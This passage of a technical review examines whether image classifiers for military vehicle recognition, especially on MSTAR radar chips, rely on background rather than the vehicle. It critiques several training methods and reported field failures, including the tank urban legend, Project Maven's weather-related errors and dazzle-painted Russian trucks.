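To put this into practice, they add a second network that computes a weight for every feature. It is supposed to give high weights to vehicle features and low weights to background features. The training loss is

*L* = CE(*F*) + *λ* Σₜ CE(*F*ₜ ⊙ *α*ₜ)

where *F* stands for the features, *α* for the weights and ⊙ for multiplication feature by feature. The sum runs over *n* repetitions of the weighted calculation.

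Nothing in this loss identifies the background. The method uses no masks and no chips with altered ground, so the second network learns its weights only from the vehicle labels. In MSTAR the ground predicts those labels, so giving high weights to ground features would also reduce the loss. The causal formula removes the influence of the background only if the weights separate vehicle from background, and the training doesn't ensure that they do.

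The experiments don't settle whether the added term reduces reliance on the background, because none of the tests replaced the ground. With the term, accuracy on the matched MSTAR test rose from 92.8% to 98.6% for VGG16, from 95.7% to 98.2% for ResNet-18 and from 98.4% to 99.2% for A-ConvNet. VGG16 also improved from 96.4% to 98.4% on four vehicle types at a depression angle of 30°, and from 90.9% to 94.0% on T72 variants missing from training. These gains are useful, but they may come from the extra capacity of the second network, which was itself a VGG16. Every chip in the variant test showed a T72, so a greater tendency to answer "T72" would also have raised that score.

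Dong and colleagues motivate their method with an experiment in which accuracy on MSTAR fell as they widened the visible square from 40 to 128 pixels. Shaya found no such fall between the central square and the whole chip. Dong's networks were weaker and trained without random shifts, so the extra pixels may have made learning harder for them. A ground cue that works in both training and test should raise matched accuracy. Peng and colleagues' swapped-ground experiment would be a much better test of the causal regulariser.

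### Penalties on attribution outside the vehicle

Attribution maps can also become part of training. The oldest widely used version, called "right for the right reasons", penalises the gradient at pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant. Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, give the loss, which for one image is

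*L* = CE + *λ*₁ Σᵢ *A*ᵢ · (∂/∂*x*ᵢ Σₖ ln *p*ₖ)² + *λ*₂ Σⱼ *θ*ⱼ²

Here *p*ₖ is the predicted probability of class *k*, and *A*ᵢ is 1 for an irrelevant pixel and 0 otherwise. The last term keeps the network's parameters *θ* small. For a radar chip, *A*ᵢ would be 1 for the ground and probably 0 for the vehicle and shadow.

A network can satisfy this penalty and still rely on the ground, because the gradient measures only the effect of small changes to the training images. Suppose the T72's field always has a brightness of 2 and the BMP2's field a brightness of 4. If a network outputs "T72" whenever the ground is darker than 3 and "BMP2" otherwise, its gradient is zero on both fields, so the penalty is zero even though every output depends only on the ground.

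Satriani and colleagues tested the penalty on 1,830 photographs of single people, half labelled male and half female, with everything outside the person marked as irrelevant. They also tested CAIPI, which adds copies of the photographs with altered backgrounds and the same label, and a combination of the two. With ordinary training, the network's accuracy was 74.6%, and 31% of background pixels had attribution above a set threshold. In the four tests of the penalty alone, that share fell to 19–23%, but accuracy also fell to 68.4–72.4%. Only two of the 22 settings tested had higher accuracy than ordinary training.

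It is unclear whether the penalty succeeded. Accuracy on matched photographs should fall if a network stops using a real shortcut, but it would also fall if the penalty merely interfered with learning. Testing on new backgrounds could have distinguished these explanations, but Satriani and colleagues report no such test. Tidier maps are weak evidence that the penalty worked, because training optimises attribution directly. They are somewhat stronger evidence for CAIPI, which changes only the images. CAIPI's tidiest map came with 66.1% accuracy, well below the starting point.

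A more general method combines attribution penalties with adversarial training, which trains a network on small changes designed to mislead it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, use the loss

*L* = *L*_cls + *λ*₁*L*_adv + *λ*₂*L*_egl + *λ*₃*L*_reg

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, and the last regularises the network with blended training images. The other two involve the Grad-CAM map *Φ*:

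*L*_adv = KL(*f*(*x*) ‖ *f*(*x*_adv)) + *λ*₄ ‖*Φ*(*x*) − *Φ*(*x*_adv)‖

*L*_egl = BCE(*Φ*(*x*), *M*(*x*))

*x*_adv is the image after the misleading change, and KL measures how far the predicted probabilities move. *L*_adv is therefore lower when the answers and maps are stable. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) measures the mismatch between the map and a mask *M* of the region the network should use. Both terms are necessary because a very stable map can still highlight the wrong region, as Chen and colleagues point out.

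On photographic benchmarks with misleading cues and shifts in image type, they report better accuracy than competing methods on ordinary images and 37% better accuracy on adversarial ones, with 16% more training time. The adversarial part could be useful for radar, because Peng and colleagues worry that a network focused on the vehicle may be easier to fool by tampering with the vehicle's pixels. But a new field is a much larger change than those used in adversarial training, so being stable against small changes doesn't guarantee that a network will be stable on new ground.

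The Grad-CAM penalty can also be low when the network still relies on the background. Each cell in VGG16's last layer draws on a window wider than the chip, so a network like this could carry information about the grass into the cells over the vehicle and use it there. The map would then match the mask even though the network identified the vehicle by the grass around it. Swapping the ground would reveal this, but another Grad-CAM map would not.

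### Real scenes and unseen types

Apart from the penalties tested on photographs, most of these experiments altered the ground in MSTAR or SAMPLE chips. This isolates reliance on the background because the vehicle stays the same, but a real change of scene also changes the vehicle's echoes and may hide part of the vehicle. Accuracy recovered almost completely on pasted ground but far less on ATRNet-STAR's real new scenes, where Shaya's plain square cut-out raised it by 8 points, to 30.8%, and HDANet scored 33.6%.

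HDANet's training may suit real scenes because it varies the vehicle as well as separating it from the ground. It rotates the chip, adds noise and replaces random pixels, then aligns the vehicle's features across the altered versions. Pasting and contrastive alignment leave the vehicle's pixels unchanged, so they can't prepare a network for a vehicle that looks different on a new surface. Shaya suggests comparing gradual dimming of the ground, pasting and attribution penalties on a real change of scene, which would show how much this limitation matters.

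Geng and colleagues tested pasting with unseen vehicle types. They withheld one to three types from SAMPLE and set a detector's threshold to accept 95% of the known vehicles. On the original ground, the detector rejected 99% to 100% of the unseen vehicles. When they put the known test vehicles on new ground, it rejected only 21% to 67% of the unseen vehicles. Training with 200 pasted chips of each known type raised this to between 87% and 89%.

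The experiment shows that changed ground can make a detector as likely to reject a known vehicle as an unknown one, and that training on varied ground helps. It doesn't test the more dangerous case of an unseen vehicle on a known type's field, because it moved only the known vehicles to new ground. The unseen vehicles kept their original ground and so had no seams, and a detector trained on pasted chips could have rejected some of them because the seams were missing. Geng and colleagues also held out the types that had been easiest to detect as unseen in earlier tests. In one of those tests, with mostly simulated training chips, the detector rejected only 23% of T72s when the T72 was the unseen type.

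## Failures observed in realistic imagery and in military use

In field images, unlike in pasting experiments, the weather, camera, distance and vehicles change along with the ground, so a classifier's errors have many possible causes. A developer can look for patterns, such as most errors occurring in blurred images, but sorting thousands of images by hand is slow. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models, which process both images and text, could do the sorting.

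### Finding groups of errors automatically

The team, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, wants an alternative to Grad-CAM mainly because using it is laborious. Each Grad-CAM map highlights a region in one image, so someone has to inspect every map, decide what the region shows and work out what the failures have in common. The maps are also poorly suited to conditions such as rain or blur, which affect the whole image.

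Their method relies on embeddings, the feature vectors of a vision-language model, which are similar for pictures with similar content. It has five steps:

1. Run the classifier on the test images and record which answers are right.
2. Compute the embedding of each image.
3. Subtract the average embedding of the image's class.
4. Compress each result to ten numbers and group the images that lie close together.
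5. Show ten images from each group to GPT-5 mini, and ask for up to five words describing what they have in common.

The classifier's accuracy in each group then indicates which conditions cause errors. The grouping doesn't use the classifier's answers, so a group can contain both right and wrong ones.

The third step is necessary because the main object tends to dominate an embedding. Alblas and colleagues assume that an embedding is roughly the sum of a part for the object and a part for its surroundings, so subtracting the class average should leave the surroundings. This works only if each class appears in varied surroundings. Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for snow and 0 for grass. If half of a vehicle type's pictures show snow, the average is 0.5, and subtracting it leaves +0.5 for snow and −0.5 for grass. But if every T-72 picture shows snow and every BMP-1 picture shows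 grass, the averages are 1 and 0, and subtracting them leaves 0 for every picture. The method could no longer separate snow from grass, although the ground would predict the vehicle perfectly, so it could miss the kind of shortcut that MSTAR contains.

The team first tried the method on 887 photographs of dogs, where a classifier named the breed correctly 90% of the time. The method found nine groups but left 53% of the photographs ungrouped. The lowest accuracy was 71%, from four errors in a group of 14 photographs with cluttered backgrounds, blur and varied lighting. If the error rate were 10% everywhere, a group of 14 would have four or more errors about 4% of the time, so with nine groups, one result this low could easily be chance.

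Every photograph was then given artificial rain, snow, motion blur or black areas, which reduced accuracy to 38%. The method sorted all the photographs into three groups: rain with snow, black bars, and motion blur with another type of blackout. It detected the planted faults, even mild ones, but merged some that would need different remedies.

### Three videos from Ukraine

The method was less informative on military vehicles. Alblas and colleagues cropped 289 vehicle images from three public videos from Ukraine and classified them with a general vision-language model, without further training. The model's accuracy on the three videos was 81%, 45% and 88%. The table shows the groups that the method found.

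| Generated description | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| silhouette, colour, angle, background, lighting | 57 | 44% |
| angle, lighting, colour, background, occlusion | 34 | 82% |
| road, forest, frontal, overcast, occluded | 50 | 84% |
| viewpoint, background, lighting, occlusion, snow | 26 | 100% |
| snow-covered background, armoured vehicles, side view, low-contrast lighting, partial occlusions | 61 | 79% |
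| viewpoint, snow, low contrast, motion blur, occlusion | 15 | 100% |
| (images in no group) | 46 | 89% |

The description of the group with 44% accuracy doesn't mention image quality, although almost all of the group's images came from the second video, which was of low quality. Words such as "angle" and "lighting" are of little use unless the angle or lighting is specified. They also repeat examples from the prompt, which asked GPT-5 mini to consider features such as angle, lighting and background. Alblas and colleagues acknowledge that a record of which video each image came from would have given the same information.

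Snow doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The three groups with snow in their descriptions contain 102 images, and the classifier correctly classified about 87% of them, compared with 78% of all 289. But frames from one video look much alike, so they provide far less evidence than 289 separate photographs would.

The experiment also can't show whether the background caused the errors in the second video. Image quality and the mix of vehicles may have differed along with the surroundings, and the team did not mask or replace any of the background. The same model both classified the vehicles and computed the embeddings, so if it can't distinguish two conditions, the grouping probably won't separate them either.

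When the team combined these images with two other military collections, they got 22 groups from 2,197 images, but most groups came from a single collection. They had tested the classifier only on the Ukrainian images, so these groups reflect differences between collections rather than classifier failures.

Alblas and colleagues suggest that the military results are weaker because vision-language models are trained on few examples of military vehicles and because the vehicles' surroundings vary little. The experiments don't separate these explanations. The researchers conclude that the method could help an analyst but not replace one, which seems right. It could direct the analyst to a difficult condition, and swapping backgrounds within that condition could then show whether the classifier relies on the ground.

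### The network that learned the weather

In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern collects many versions of a much older story, the classic example of a military failure traced to the background, and concludes that it probably never happened. In the story, an army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network passes a test on held-out photographs but fails on new ones. Someone then notices that the photographs with tanks were taken in different weather from those without, and that the network had learned to tell the weather apart.

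Versions of the tank story contradict one another. In a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, the tank photographs were taken on a sunny day, while in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 version they were taken on cloudy days. In other versions, the cue is the time of day or how the film was developed. None leads back to an original study. In *Detecting Tanks*, jefftk considered one well-known dataset as the source but ruled it out because the story was already in print in 1992. The Dreyfus article calls the story a "legend", but the version in Hubert Dreyfus's book of the same year omits the word. The AI Incident Database's *Report 422* nonetheless files Gwern's sceptical essay under an incident called "Image Classification of Battle Tanks".

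The story may have begun with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a talk on a network that detected tanks. In a 2013 email, he recalled suggesting, about half a century earlier, that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He didn't claim that anyone had checked. Gwern thinks the talk was about work by Kanal and Randall, who published a paper in 1964 on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Their image processing removed absolute brightness, so their system could hardly have relied on brightness as Fredkin suggested.

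That link is plausible but a guess. The Army classified the project's final reports, so the lack of a published failure is weaker evidence than it would be for open research. Kanal later recalled that the method had worked well.

One version describes the right test, which changes the vehicle and the background separately. According to an unsourced, pseudonymous Reddit comment from 2015, quoted by Gwern, the US Army had image-recognising missile seekers that worked very well on tanks in northern Germany but badly elsewhere. Other vehicles in the German forests also triggered them, but tanks in the desert did not. Such results would show that the seekers relied on the trees.

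Gwern also argues that a modern network would be unlikely to fail in this way, because developers normalise brightness, vary the training images, start from networks trained on large photograph collections and inspect heat maps. This is convincing for overall brightness, but less so for other background cues. A heat map can easily miss a cue spread across a whole field. The tank story is probably false, but radar researchers have since measured the effect it describes. Li and colleagues found that on MSTAR, a ConvNeXt pre-trained on photographs still got about half its score from the clutter.

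### The Air Force's 25%

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force officer for intelligence and surveillance, described a recent test of an experimental target recogniser. Defense One originally reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) carried that December.

The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanted view. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor with a view from almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but confident that it was right 90% of the time.

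The 90% is therefore the program's own confidence, not a measured success rate. If that confidence were accurate, about 90 of every 100 answers given with 90% confidence would have been right, but only about 25 were. A rule that rejected low-confidence answers might have let most of these errors through. The article doesn't report the accuracy for the first sensor, the number of images or the accuracy expected from guessing, so the size of the drop is unknown.

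Simpson blamed the training data, but he didn't trace the errors to the background. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. A missile has a different outline when seen from above, so even a program that relied entirely on the missile could have failed. In ATRNet-STAR, a change of depression angle alone caused a large loss in performance.

In 2026, Air Force Times repeated the figure as the program's accuracy "in real conditions", but Defense One had described a test with a second sensor and had not reported any use in operations.

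### Project Maven in bad weather

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by applying AI to drone video and later added other sources, including satellite images. According to Air Force Times, Maven correctly identifies about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy falls below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. The article takes these figures from Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, but doesn't give the number of images, the types of object or the sensor. Maven consists of many algorithms, so a single accuracy figure is hard to interpret.

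The journalist Katrina Manson reports in her book on Maven that more than half of the software's detections were wrong in its early use in Somalia, according to Kraus's (2026) review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. This figure shouldn't be compared directly with the 60%, because it is the share of detections that are wrong, not the share of objects identified. If 100 vehicles are in view, and the software finds 60 of them but also marks 70 other things as vehicles, it has found 60% of the vehicles, but about 54% of its detections are wrong.

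The "below 30%" figure covers bad weather and poor visibility in general, not snow in particular. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, reports that the algorithms struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, but it gives no accuracy for either. A missing turret changes the vehicle itself, while snow can change both the vehicle and the ground.

Accuracy in snow alone cannot show whether a classifier fails because it relies on the background or because snow hides the vehicle. Suppose two classifiers both identify 60% of vehicles in clear conditions and 30% in snow. One could rely only on the vehicle and do worse because snow covers the features it uses, while the other could rely only on the ground and do worse because snow changes how the ground looks.

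| Vehicle | Ground | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | clear | 60% | 60% |
| clear | snowy | 60% | 30% |
| snow-covered | clear | 30% | 60% |
| snow-covered | snowy | 30% | 30% |

Field reports usually compare only the first and last rows, which are the same for both classifiers. The classifiers would differ in the middle rows, but no published account of Maven describes a test of those rows. Falling snow, low cloud and poor light also degrade the whole image, which would add a third possible cause.

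The Maven figures still show that accuracy in good weather is a poor guide to accuracy in bad weather. A commander could require more human checking in bad weather without knowing why accuracy falls, but a developer would need to know the cause, because classifier B needs training pictures with more varied ground, while classifier A needs training pictures of vehicles partly covered in snow.

Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said in a Military Times article carried by Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. His figure is an estimate from experience. Camouflage depends on how well the vehicle's appearance matches the ground, so the figure doesn't separate the effect of the vehicle from that of the background.

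### Dazzle-painted trucks

In 2026, Russian military trucks in occupied parts of Ukraine began appearing in bold black-and-white patterns. Newdick (2026) reported in June, in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, that the paint appeared designed to confuse machine vision. These trucks are a useful contrast because only the vehicle changes while the road stays the same, as in the third row of the table.

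A classifier that relies entirely on the vehicle could fail on a repainted truck if it had learned the usual green paint, while one that had learned to associate a stretch of road with trucks might still give the right answer. A classifier's result on a repainted truck is therefore not evidence of whether it relies on the vehicle or the background.

Experts disagree about how much the paint matters. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy told the broadcaster RFE/RL that patterns missing from a drone's database would "certainly have an effect" on its detector. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said that the paint makes the trucks unlike the classifier's training images, but that developers could retrain it on pictures of painted trucks. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from his Radionavigation Laboratory, quotes him more cautiously as saying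 that an AI "may not realize what it is looking at".

Other experts doubt that the paint works. UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны*, a Russian-language report, cites Ukrainian specialists who consider it almost pointless against machine vision because the dazzle paint of the First World War was meant to mislead people using optical rangefinders on ships. That argument is weak, since a pattern can affect a neural network even if it was designed to fool people. Aktuálně.cz's *Proč ruské Kamazy vypadají jako zebry?* quotes the Ukrainian outlet Defence Express, which expects the paint to have very little effect on a human drone operator, who might not even notice it through a thermal camera. This may well be true, but it doesn't address the paint's effect on a classifier.

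None of these reports gives a classifier's accuracy with and without the paint. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that Ukraine was adapting to new camouflage, but he declined to give specifics.

De Cubber also pointed out that a classifier trained on military buses shouldn't label school buses as military. Training it to accept a much wider range of paint could make such mistakes more likely. A fair test would therefore compare the same military trucks with and without the paint on the same roads, and count how often the classifier mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones.
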